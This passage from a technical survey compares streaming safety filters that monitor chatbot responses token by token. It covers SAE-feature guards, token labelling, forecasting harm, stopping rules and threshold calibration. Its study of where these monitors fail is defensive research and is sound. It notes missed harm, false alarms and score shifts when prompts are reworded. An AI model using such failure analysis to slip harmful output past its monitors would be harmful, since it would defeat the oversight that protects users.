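SimpleSafetyTests makes up a third of the prompt average but contains only harmful prompts, so it can't measure false alarms. A filter that flagged everything would score 1.0 on it, above NExT-Guard's 0.995. On SafeRLHF, all fourteen rival filters score below 0.667 in the figures from Fang and colleagues. If half of the SafeRLHF responses are harmful, flagging everything would score 0.667 and beat all fourteen, which is another reason to distrust a large lead there. NExT-Guard's own 0.888 is harder to dismiss, because flagging everything would reach that score only if 80% of the responses were harmful.

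Fang and colleagues include this baseline in their chart of the layer test but not in their main results. In that test, they ran the filter on SAEs from layers 9, 18 and 27 of a 36-layer model, using Aegis 2.0, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. Moving from layer 9 to layer 18 raised F1 by about 0.20 on average, and layer 27 did about as well as layer 18. A score in the low 0.80s would drop to the low 0.60s at layer 9, so the filter there may have done no better than flagging everything. The weakness of early layers is consistent with Jiao and colleagues' finding that plain probes work best in the middle of the model.

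Fang and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, which has no special training as a guard, and F1 was still between 0.80 and 0.85 with the middle and late layers. A filter of this kind could therefore use the chatbot's own activations, so the operator wouldn't need to run a guard model.

### Public or purpose-built

Fang and colleagues call NExT-Guard "training-free". In the abstract and introduction, they write that it uses public SAEs trained on the language model that the guard model was built from. But when describing their experiments, they write that they built it by training an SAE on the guard model itself, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen. The abstract on the ICML 2026 conference page still describes the SAEs as pretrained.

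Either account is possible. Neuronpedia lists a public SAE from an independent developer for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, one of the layers tested. The Qwen team's own SAEs were released in May 2026, two months after NExT-Guard, so the original experiments can't have used them.

If the SAE was public, anyone with a few labelled conversations can build a similar filter with little compute. If Fang and colleagues trained it on the guard's activations, the comparison should include the compute used for that training, and the results don't show that an SAE made for one model works on a fine-tuned version of that model. Either way, the method needs labelled texts, but it doesn't need token labels or changes to the guard's weights.

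### A catalogue of labelled safety features

NExT-Guard selects features by their statistics, and a developer interprets them afterwards. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from what features mean. They trained SAEs on five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and published labels for 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. Safe-SAIL provides a catalogue of features and a tool for looking up which ones a text activates. It isn't a filter, and its main experiments don't measure blocking accuracy.

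To find the relevant features, Weng and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of queries. The first query in each pair contains a sensitive concept, and the second is a language model's rewrite that removes the concept while changing as little else as possible. A feature for that concept should activate on the first query but not the second. This is a stricter test than comparing unrelated safe and unsafe texts, which differ in many ways besides harm.

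A language model then read examples of text at different levels of each feature's activity and wrote a label. To check the label, a second model used only the label and a text to predict where in the text the feature would be active. Weng and colleagues scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Predicting activity for every token was expensive, so they split each text into eight segments and asked for a yes or no on whether the feature would be active in each. This cut the cost by 55%, and the scores correlated at 0.8 with those from the token-by-token method.

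The labels are rough. DeepSeek-R1 produced the best ones, with an average correlation of 0.33, but about a fifth of them fell below 0.2, the level above which Weng and colleagues consider a feature interpretable. A label such as "human trafficking" gives a developer a useful hint about what the filter responded to, but doesn't reliably predict when the feature will be active.

The number of safety features also depends heavily on k. On one part of layer 17, Weng and colleagues found 366 safety features with k set to 20, 1,160 with 200, 264 with 1,000, and none with 2,000. Reconstruction error fell with each increase in k. Safety topics are a small part of ordinary language, and the researchers think a less sparse SAE gives fewer features to rare topics. An SAE can therefore reproduce the activations almost perfectly and still be useless for filtering, so developers should check a public SAE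 for safety features before using it.

Even a good catalogue of features can miss content that the model recognizes. Weng and colleagues asked the model about the main function of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each, and recorded three features linked to adult content. For OnlyFans, the model usually answered that it was an adult site, but all three features barely activated. The model's answers show that this information was somewhere in its activations, but a filter that relied on those three features would have missed it.

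### Do SAE features beat plain probes?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison between linear probes on SAE features and classifiers on raw activations. It covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Few of the tasks concern safety. The researchers tested five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including a linear probe and a small neural network. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

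Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a developer would do better with SAE probes among the available methods. Their imagined developer tries every method, picks the one that scores best on separate validation data, and only then looks at the test score. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best on the test data would have overstated their performance. With plenty of data, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average AUROC, and the developer chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks.

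SAE probes brought no average improvement with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half of the labels flipped. The researchers had expected SAEs to help most when data was poor, because a short list of meaningful features leaves less room for a probe to learn chance patterns in the training set. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than a plain linear probe.

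Part of the reason is that some of the chosen features were also related to the probe's target only by accident. A probe for the phrase "living room" included a feature for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Cutting the probe from eight features to the single most relevant one raised its AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024. A developer can make this repair only because the features have readable labels, so the labels were of some practical use. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE features to find accidental patterns and labelling errors in the data, but they got similar results with plain probes.

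Smaller studies found similar results. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) picks the single best detector for each class using 600 texts and scores it on 1,200 others. Raw coordinates did better than features from small SAEs. The sycophancy result in *A Few Bad Neurons* is a third example. Anthropic's filter for live traffic uses a plain linear probe, although Cunningham and colleagues don't present that choice as a judgment of SAEs.

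A filter that keeps only 32 features is readable but probably loses some accuracy. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used 1,024 features in their SAE probes because the results of Kantamneni and colleagues kept improving up to about 512. They also note that adjusting for differences in scale between features helps mainly when a probe uses fewer than 32. NExT-Guard makes a similar adjustment by dividing by the standard deviations, which is sensible for such a short list. A bigger dictionary would not easily recover the lost accuracy, since an SAE with 262,000 features did worse in Tyagi and Heimersheim's tests than one with 16,000.

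There is less evidence for SAE features. Kantamneni et al. cite two positive results for SAE probes, Bricken et al. (2024) and Gallifant et al. (2025). Kantamneni et al. also followed up some of the uses that Bricken et al. had suggested, including concepts spread over several tokens. SAEs looked promising there until the team improved the plain baselines.

NExT-Guard would be the best evidence for SAEs in streaming filters if it included a comparison with a plain linear probe trained on the same layer and the same labelled conversations. None of its fourteen baselines is such a probe, though one would take little compute to train. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the F1 scores how much of the performance comes from the SAE and how much from a good layer and well-matched labels.

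Short lists of features may also be fragile. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) presented the same request in different ways, for instance by adding an irrelevant sentence or a formatting wrapper, and measured which features changed. In all 27 SAEs they tested, changes to the context or wrapper changed the features more than small edits to words and punctuation did.

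They then trained two linear safety classifiers on SAE features, one for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B, and kept them fixed while they reworded the prompts. Up to 20 features per prompt accounted for 43% of the total movement in the Gemma classifier's score and 56% in the Llama classifier's. On average, these features moved the score about 11 times as much as other features with similar weights in the Gemma classifier, and about 17 times as much in the Llama classifier. A developer who inspects only the weights would therefore overlook the features most likely to cause a mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether a plain probe would work better under the same rewording, because both classifiers use SAE features.

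## Finding the token at which harm begins

Most safety data sets have one label for each response. If a response about burglary has the label "unsafe", the data doesn't show whether the harm began at the 5th token or the 150th. Copying the label to every token would mark openings such as "Sure" and "The" as unsafe whenever the response later turned harmful. Better token labels can help more than a better architecture, as they did for ADTGuard.

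A token-level label can mean that the text so far is unsafe or that it is likely to become unsafe. Suppose a user asks how to burgle a house and the response begins "To get in without a key, you first need". Nothing harmful has appeared yet, but harmful instructions will probably follow. Most training methods teach a filter to detect text that is already unsafe, while the forecasting filters published in 2026 also use the text that is likely to follow.

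### Labelling the words

Li and colleagues built a data set called FineHarm, which has about 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every word. They took responses from the WildGuard data set and generated more harmful ones with an uncensored version of Llama 3.1. Three moderation tools voted on whether each new response was harmful. Software then labelled the words in three steps:

1. A language model splits the response into sentences and marks each one as harmful or harmless.
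2. The response stays in the data set only if its sentence labels fit its overall label. A harmful response needs at least one harmful sentence, and a benign response can't have any.
3. In each harmful sentence, a grammar tool picks out the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and labels them harmful. All other words count as harmless.

In "Force the lock with a crowbar", the harmful words would be "force", "lock" and "crowbar". About a third of the words in FineHarm's harmful responses are labeled harmful.

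This rule is crude, but Li and colleagues had tried two other methods and found neither reliable when they checked the labels by hand. One marked words whose probability differed greatly between an uncensored model and a safety-trained version of it. The other had GPT-4o mini delete as few words as possible until the response was harmless, and marked the deleted words. Filters trained on the three kinds of labels had macro F1 scores (the average of F1 for harmful and for benign responses) of 0.979 for the grammar rule, 0.928 for deletion and 0.899 for probabilities. These scores measure decisions about whole responses, so they don't show that the word labels are correct.

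The second step seems to have removed many difficult cases. Li and colleagues started with 29,564 benign responses and ended with 16,245. If this step accounts for the whole drop, the language model marked a sentence as harmful in 45% of the responses labelled benign. This is probably due in part to its instructions, which were to mark "sensitive" sentences as well as harmful ones. The discarded responses would be benign text that looks harmful, which a filter needs in its training data. The test set is a tenth of the same data, so it lacks such text too.

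### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues used FineHarm to train the Streaming Content Monitor, a separate guard model based on Qwen2.5. It has a token scorer, which runs at every token, and a holistic scorer, which judges the whole response from the last token's activations. Training minimises a sum of three penalties:

L = α L_tok + (1 − α) L_hol + β L_logic

L_tok penalises wrong token scores, L_hol penalises wrong response scores, and α and β set the balance. The third penalty links the two scorers:

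L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol × c_max)

Here c_hol is the holistic score and c_max is the highest token score in the response. If c_hol is 0.9, the penalty is −log(0.28), or 1.27, when c_max is 0.2, and falls to 0.05 when c_max is 0.95. The penalty therefore pushes the token scorer to find at least one harmful token in any response that looks harmful as a whole.

Li and colleagues also intend that a benign response should contain no harmful tokens, but the formula hardly enforces this. With a holistic score of 0.1 and a token score of 0.95, the penalty is 0.005. The filter therefore has to learn this constraint from the token labels. After training, the developer removes the holistic scorer and keeps the token scorer.

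The main benefit was fewer false alarms. Li and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter monitor with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, trained on complete responses and run on every prefix (the response up to a given token). Both caught at least 97% of harmful responses, but the model trained on complete responses flagged 37% of benign responses, compared with 2% for the monitor. Removing the logic penalty lowered macro F1 by 0.009 to 0.054, depending on model size. Setting α to 0, which takes the token labels out of training, led to frequent false alarms.

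### Generating continuations from each prefix

The Qwen team found the onset of harm by testing what could follow each prefix. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the procedure for a response that already has the label "unsafe" or "controversial":

1. Several language models write continuations of the prefix, called rollouts.
2. The full-text version of Qwen3Guard classifies each completed response.
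3. If at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial, the prefix passes the rollout test. The team chose 85% because it matched human judgements well in pilot experiments.
4. A large Qwen model then acts as a judge. It reads only the prefix, with instructions not to guess what comes next, and decides whether the text is unsafe as it stands.
5. The first token where the rollout test and the judge agree is the onset. That token and all later ones get the response's label, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

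Suppose a user asks how to burgle a house, and the response includes instructions for using a crowbar. If the models write 20 continuations for each prefix, at least 17 must be unsafe. The numbers below are invented.

| Response so far | Unsafe continuations | Rollout test | Judge | Token label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure. | 12 of 20 | not passed | not needed | safe |
| Sure. To get in without a key, you first need | 18 of 20 | passed | safe | safe |
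| Sure. To get in without a key, you first need a crowbar to force the back door | 19 of 20 | passed | unsafe | unsafe (onset) |

Without the judge, the onset would fall at "need" or earlier, before the response has given any harmful information. The 18 unsafe continuations are mostly due to the user's request and the models' tendency to answer it. A filter trained on such labels would learn to flag harmless words that often come before harmful ones.

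The rollouts probably also correct some of the judge's mistakes. A judge might wrongly flag advice on preventing overdoses because it contains the word "overdose", but most continuations would be harmless, so the rollout test would not confirm that the prefix is harmful.

This procedure takes a lot of computation. Testing every prefix of a 200-token response with 20 continuations each means generating and classifying 4,000 texts.

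The Qwen team's rule also labels everything after harm begins as unsafe, even if the response returns to a harmless subject. One FineHarm response sorts some numbers, writes a poem, explains how to break into an email account and ends with a recipe for a spinach omelette. FineHarm labels only the hacking passage as harmful, but the Qwen team's rule would also label the recipe unsafe. In use, a filter that stops at the first harmful token would never reach the recipe, but the labels still affect what the filter learns about recipes during training.

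### Disagreement between annotators

People agree much better on whether a response is harmful than on where the harm starts. The Qwen team combined the votes of several models to label whole responses, and these labels matched human ones with an F1 above 0.9. For individual tokens, the team reports low agreement between human annotators, without giving a figure. Its annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence instead. The team dropped samples whose annotations were still inconsistent, which left 813 ordinary responses and 569 that also include the model's reasoning before its answer.

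The 813 responses are an easy test of timing. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) note in *Predict, Don't React* that the marked sentence comes first in 91% of them. All 813 are unsafe, so a filter that stopped every response immediately would get a perfect score. Kavumba and colleagues count a stop as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence, because such sentences often open with neutral words. A more precise measure would need token labels that annotators agree on.

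### Training with response labels only

Some methods don't use token labels. NExT-Guard uses sparse autoencoder features chosen because they separate unsafe responses from safe ones. Cunningham and colleagues trained Anthropic's linear probe on one label per exchange (the user's prompt plus the response) and changed the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises.

The standard loss trains the probe poorly on openings that harmful and harmless responses share. Suppose two responses begin "The quickest way into a locked house is". One continues with a crowbar and is labeled 1, and the other continues with a locksmith and is labeled 0. Every token gets its response's label, so the opening's target is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, and the probe learns to score it 0.5. That is a reasonable forecast, since half the continuations are harmful. But a probe meant to detect whether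 harm has already appeared should score the opening near 0, because the opening itself is harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. The first smooths the scores. At each token, the probe averages its logits (its scores before the sigmoid) over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) × (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁)

The team set M to 16, so a single odd token can't produce a high score because several tokens in a row have to look harmful.

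The second change gives the tokens unequal weights in the loss:

loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong yes-or-no prediction. It is −log σ(z̄) if the label y is 1 and −log(1 − σ(z̄)) if y is 0. The weights add up to 1 over the response, and tokens with high logits get most of the weight. The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are. A very large τ makes them nearly equal, while a τ near 0 puts nearly all the weight on the highest logit. The team used τ = 1.

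Three short responses with four smoothed logits each show the effect:

| Response | Smoothed logits | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a harmless opening | −3, −3, 2, 3 | 1.57 | 0.08 |
| Harmful, but the probe misses it | −3, −3, −3, −3 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | −3, −3, −3, 3 | 0.80 | 3.03 |

In the first row, equal weights penalise the probe heavily for scoring the opening as harmless. With softmax weights, each of the two opening tokens has a weight of only 0.002, so the penalty almost disappears. The locksmith response still lowers the shared opening's score, because all its tokens should score low and the opening has a normal share of the weight in that response. The crowbar response barely raises the score, so the probe learns to score the opening as harmless.

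The second row shows that the probe can't reduce its loss by scoring everything as harmless. If all the logits are equally low, the weights are equal and the full penalty applies. In the third row, one false alarm is penalized almost four times as heavily as it is with equal weights. This suits a streaming filter, where a single flag can block the rest of a response.

Cunningham and colleagues tested both changes on their collection of weapons-related attacks. Each change alone reduced the number of attacks the probe missed, and the two together reduced it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or much longer ones. The new loss also beat two versions of an older method that trains on the highest score so far. That method can be hard to optimise because only the token with the highest score affects the update.

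This loss doesn't reward early flags. If harm starts at token 50 but the probe's scores become high only at token 200, the low scores in between have so little weight that they add almost nothing to the loss. The experiments don't measure this delay, because Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may make the probe look more successful than it is.

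### Forecasting harm

Kavumba and colleagues designed StreamGuard, published in April 2026, to stop a response before the harmful part appears. It is a guard model that predicts how harmful the likely continuations of a prefix are. The ideal target for a prompt x and the response so far, y₁ to yₜ, is an average over possible endings:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[harm(x, y₁…yₜ + ending)]

Here harm() is a score between 0 and 1 from a safety classifier, and E is the average over endings that language models are likely to write. Kavumba and colleagues estimate this average from 16 endings per prefix, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models. The full-text version of Qwen3Guard scores each completed response, and the average score becomes the training target for that prefix.

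StreamGuard uses much the same rollouts as the Qwen team but without a judge or an 85% cutoff. In the burglary example, the three prefixes would get targets of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, whereas the Qwen team labels them safe, safe and unsafe. StreamGuard's default threshold is 0.5, so a perfect forecaster would stop the response at "Sure", even though 8 of the 20 continuations from there are harmless.

Even a perfect forecaster therefore raises false alarms, because some of the responses it stops would have turned out harmless. A perfect detector of text that is already unsafe avoids these false alarms but can't act until some harmful text exists. In practice both kinds of filter also make ordinary mistakes, so experiments are needed to measure the difference between them.

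The best evidence comes from a test where Kavumba and colleagues changed how they combined the 16 scores but kept the model and training data the same. If the target is the highest score, a prefix counts as dangerous when any continuation is harmful, whereas the lowest score requires every continuation to be harmful, which is close to "already unsafe". The timing columns use the Qwen team's 813 responses. The false alarms come from harmless XSTest responses that share wording with unsafe requests, and the F1 is an average over six sets of responses.

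| Training target | Stopped on time | Never stopped | False alarms | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of 16 scores | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 0.790 |
| Average of 16 scores | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0.819 |
| Lowest of 16 scores | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 0.809 |

Using the average score instead of the lowest stops many more responses on time and raises the false alarm rate by only 0.4 percentage points, about the variation between training runs. Using the highest score adds another 2.3 points and lowers average F1 below that of the other two. A moderate amount of forecasting therefore added few false alarms on this test, but it may add more on responses to harmful-looking prompts, where the text could turn harmful or stay safe.

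StreamGuard also did slightly better than the streaming Qwen3Guard. Its largest version averaged 0.819 on responses, against 0.810 for the best streaming Qwen3Guard. The two 8-billion-parameter versions had nearly equal false alarm rates on the XSTest responses, 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard, but the mid-sized StreamGuard had a higher rate than the mid-sized Qwen3Guard, 6.0% against 4.9%. These comparisons are weak evidence about forecasting itself, because the two filters also differ in their base models and training data. StreamGuard had the advantage of training on data from several of the collections in the test.

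A forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B, the resulting filter stopped 93.8% of the harmful responses on time, with 5.2% false alarms. With only Qwen2.5 7B, the filter stopped 85.9% on time, with 4.4% false alarms. If the chatbot refuses harmful requests more often than the models that wrote the continuations, the filter will probably overestimate the risk at the start of the chatbot's responses.

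Forecasting has two advantages over marking an exact onset. It doesn't need a target for every token, since training on the first token and then every eighth one gave the same average F1 on responses as training on every token. The targets also belong to pieces of text rather than token positions, so they still apply to a model with a different tokenizer. Kavumba and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on targets prepared for Llama, and it averaged 0.813, compared with 0.802 for a Llama model of similar size.

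### Checking a flag against the likely future

*FreoStream*, from June 2026, cancels false alarms by predicting how the response will continue. The smallest streaming Qwen3Guard scores each token. When it flags one, a second copy of the model, with some added weights for reasoning, summarizes what is likely to come next and then reasons about the whole text. FreoStream blocks the response only if the copy also classifies it as unsafe.

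To train the second copy, the researchers took 6,240 responses that a larger streaming Qwen3Guard had flagged, some of them harmless. GPT-4o predicted the rest of each response from the part before the flag, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed predictions that didn't match the real continuation. GPT-4o was then given the correct label and wrote the reasoning.

The check reduced false alarms. FreoStream blocked 28.7% of GPT-4o's harmless but sensitive responses without the check and 7.2% with it. For DeepSeek-R1's responses, the rate fell from 20.9% to 9.4%. The share of jailbreak attacks that succeeded hardly changed, from 12.0% to 12.5% with GPT-4o and from 6.5% to 6.4% with DeepSeek-R1. Part of the training data came from the same family as one of the four over-refusal tests, but false alarms also fell on the other three.

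A larger filter can achieve much of this reduction without any reasoning. The plain 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard blocked 11.4% of the harmless GPT-4o responses, compared with 28.4% for the smallest version, but it let more attacks through (24.0% against 17.2%). It is uncertain how much adding FreoStream improves this larger filter, because the paper reports an average false alarm rate for the plain filter of 16.7% in that experiment and about 11% in its main results, without explaining the difference.

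The check can cancel a flag but can't add one, so it doesn't catch harm that the first filter misses. The second copy can write up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict, and the chatbot continues its response in the meantime. To keep harmful text off the screen, an operator would have to delay displaying the response until the check is finished.

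## Turning token scores into a decision to stop

A filter that stops a response at the first token above the threshold will stop many harmless responses, even if it is almost always right about individual tokens. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless tokens and its errors are independent. It will then stop 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token responses (1 − 0.9999^1000). It will also stop 1% of harmless 100-token responses and 63% of harmless 10,000-token responses, and a model's written-out reasoning can be that long. To stop only 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token responses, it could flag no more than one harmless token in a million.

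Real guard models have the same problem. *SentGuard* reports a test of WildGuard, a full-text guard, that included 683 safe responses, most of them with the model's reasoning. When WildGuard classified each complete response once, its F1 was 0.954, so it flagged at most about 50 of the safe responses, or 7%. When it classified the text so far after every phrase, and one flag was enough to flag the whole response, it flagged 45% of the safe responses. Part of the increase comes from the repeated opportunities for a false positive, and part from WildGuard's training on complete texts, which makes it less reliable on fragments.

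### Waiting for more evidence

The simplest remedy is to require two flagged tokens in a row. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags a response at a token only if it classifies both that token and the one before it as unsafe or controversial. The report calls this debouncing, an electronics term for filtering out the brief flicker of a switch as it closes. If errors are independent and occur at the same rate as before, the chance of two false flags on any given pair of tokens is 1 in 100 million, so the filter would stop 0.001% of harmless 1,000-token answers. The rule delays a correct stop by one token.

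The Streaming Content Monitor of Li and colleagues stops a response once it has flagged k tokens, which don't have to be consecutive. With independent errors and k = 2, it would stop about 0.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Because the count never resets, false stops become more likely as answers get longer, and the same rule would stop 26% of harmless 10,000-token answers.

Raising k increased the monitor's precision on the FineHarm data from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered its recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Since about 44% of the responses in FineHarm are harmful, these figures imply that false alarms fell from roughly 15% of benign responses to 1.5%. Li and colleagues leave the choice of k to the operator, but suggest a low value for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where interruptions annoy users.

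A third option is to average. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic averages its logits over 16 tokens during training. In use, it keeps an exponential moving average:

mₜ = a × zₜ + (1 − a) × mₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is the newest logit, mₜ is the running average, and a is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old logits lose weight. The software stores only one number per response, whereas a 16-token window would need the last 16 logits.

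Averaging slows the filter down. Suppose the logits are −3 in harmless text and 3 in harmful text, and the filter stops when the average rises above 0. With a 16-token window, it stops at the ninth harmful token.

Rules that wait for further tokens can also miss very short answers. If a user asks whether two household chemicals are safe to mix and the model wrongly answers "Yes", there is no second token to confirm the flag. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that this weakness hardly affects F1, because most test sets contain few short harmful responses. To catch such answers, their filter, a small guard model from November 2026, stops the response if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two in a row score at least 0.70.

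The table applies four rules to invented scores. The first three use a threshold of 0.70.

| Response | Token scores | Any one token | Two in a row | Average of four | HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with one odd token | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | stops | continues | continues | continues |
| Slowly turns harmful | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | stops at token 3 | stops at token 4 | stops at token 5 | stops at token 4 |
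| Harmful one-word answer | 0.98 | stops | misses it | misses it | stops |

The HaloGuard rule gets all three right, but any single token that scores above 0.975 can cause a false alarm. The filter's multilingual version stops an answer only after three tokens in a row score 0.675 or higher, so it can't stop an answer shorter than three tokens.

### Errors that come in clusters

These remedies work best when errors are independent, but a filter's errors usually aren't. Neighbouring tokens have almost the same context, and their activations contain much of the same information. A filter that mistakes a history of poisons for instructions at one token will probably make the same mistake at the next.

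The table below shows the effect for the two-in-a-row rule. In every case, the filter flags an average of 1 in 10,000 harmless tokens, and the answers are 1,000 tokens long. The cases differ only in how likely a false flag is to repeat at the next token.

| Chance that a false flag repeats | Harmless answers stopped at the first flag | Harmless answers stopped by two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent errors) | 9.5% | 0.001% |
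| 50% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

When false flags cluster, the same number falls in fewer answers, which lowers the figures in the middle column. But clustering also removes nearly all the benefit of waiting for a second flag. Waiting cuts false stops by a factor of almost 10,000 if errors are independent, but only by a factor of two if a false flag repeats half the time.

Averaging has the same limitation. If the noise in a single score has variance σ² and any two scores in a window of M tokens have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

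σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

Averaging 16 independent scores shrinks the typical error to a quarter of its original size. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the error shrinks only to 73%, and a much longer window would barely reduce it further.

In the worst case, the filter is wrong about the whole response. Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of their guard based its scores mostly on the prompt rather than the answer, so it flagged refusals and harmful answers alike, at or near the first token. They tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. No rule for combining token scores can fix this, because all the tokens in a wrongly flagged refusal may have high scores.

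The cause was in the training data. Of 144,721 unsafe responses, only 2.2% contained any safe text before the harm, so the guard could get most labels right from the prompt alone. Lenin and colleagues wrote 106,043 new responses in matched pairs, trained a copy of the guard on them, and averaged the copy's weights with the original's. False positives on six test sets fell from 1,465 to 912. An earlier attempt relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. It halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe.

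### Setting the threshold on whole responses

An operator doesn't need to know how a filter's errors cluster in order to control false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define a false alarm as a flag anywhere in a safe response and choose the threshold from complete responses. In terms of harm scores, their method works as follows:

1. Collect n safe responses that resemble the traffic the filter will see.
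2. Run the filter on each one and record the highest score that any token gets.
3. Pick the acceptable share of false alarms, ε.
4. Set the threshold as low as possible while keeping (k + 1) / (n + 1) at or below ε, where k is the number of responses whose highest score passes the threshold.

With 999 safe responses and a limit of 1%, the threshold can allow false alarms on at most 9 of them. Each response counts once, however many false flags it contains, so the calculation is valid for any pattern of errors within a response. The same procedure works with averaged scores or with the lower score of each neighbouring pair.

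Strict limits need a lot of data. For a limit of 0.05%, the operator needs at least 1,999 safe responses, even if none raises an alarm. The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of calibration responses, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Schirmer and colleagues offer a more cautious version that holds for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets. It usually needs more data and sets a higher threshold. Neither guarantee holds if the operator's traffic differs from the calibration data.

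Schirmer and colleagues compared this single threshold with a more elaborate method called e-valuator, which trains a separate model for each step of a response and adds up the evidence of harm as the text grows. On FineHarm, with scores from a small version of the Streaming Content Monitor, the single threshold caught more harmful responses than e-valuator did. On conversations in which Anthropic's testers had tried to provoke harmful replies, one version of e-valuator caught the most. The single threshold raised alarms earlier on both datasets.

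The quality of the scores made a bigger difference than the method of turning them into alarms. The monitor that Li and colleagues had trained on FineHarm caught nearly all the harmful responses in that dataset. Llama Guard, which scored the Anthropic conversations, caught fewer than 80% regardless of the method.

A threshold chosen on the test data makes a filter look better than it is. Lenin and colleagues estimate that choosing a separate threshold for each test set would add about 0.03 to their average F1. They used one rule for all six sets but still chose its two thresholds on the test data. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each set and scored the filter on the other half, F1 was 0.833 instead of 0.836, so choosing them on the test data had little effect.

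### Checking a phrase before showing it

SentGuard, a guard model published in June 2026, checks a chatbot's response one phrase at a time. A buffer collects tokens until it reaches a comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. The guard then evaluates the prompt and the response so far, and the software shows the new phrase only if the guard approves it. *SentGuard* calls these units sentences, but they average only about 10 tokens because commas also end them.

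Scoring each finished phrase instead of each token leaves fewer chances for a false alarm, because a 160-token response gets about 16 checks instead of 160. It also means the guard never scores "The quickest way into a locked house is to call a" without its last word.

The buffer adds little delay because the guard checks one phrase while the chatbot writes the next. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, and a chatbot that writes 160 tokens per second needs 62.5 milliseconds for a 10-token phrase, so the guard finishes first. Only the check on the last phrase adds to the total time, so the overall delay is 36 milliseconds. If the chatbot paused after every phrase, the 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the guard falls slightly behind, and the delay grows to about 100 milliseconds. These figures come from replaying stored responses at simulated speeds, not from a live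 service. The user also sees no text until the first phrase is complete.

Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two phrases and raised a false alarm at some point in 7.41% of safe ones. The table compares it with the 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard.

| Test set | Caught within two phrases, SentGuard | Caught within two phrases, Qwen3Guard | False alarms, SentGuard | False alarms, Qwen3Guard |
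|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The fifth set, StreamSafe, comes from the same collection as SentGuard's training data, so it favours SentGuard. On the other four, the two filters have similar false alarm rates, and SentGuard flags unsafe responses sooner, especially on WildGuardTest.

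An earlier flag isn't necessarily better, though, because the test counts phrases from the start of the response rather than from where the harm begins. If a response turns harmful in its fifth phrase, a filter that flags the first one gets full credit, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. The false alarm rates rule out a filter that flags everything, but not one that relies mainly on the prompt.

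Much of SentGuard's speed comes from training on unfinished responses. A version trained only on complete responses caught 61.3% of the unsafe WildGuardTest responses within two phrases, compared with 88.7% for the full version. The paper gives no false alarm rates for this comparison, so some of the gain may come from flagging responses more readily.

Stopping early also saves computation. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard stopped unsafe responses after 4.7% of their tokens on average, which avoided generating about 450 more tokens per response. The saving was smallest on BeaverTails, at about 64 tokens.

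### How early the filters stop

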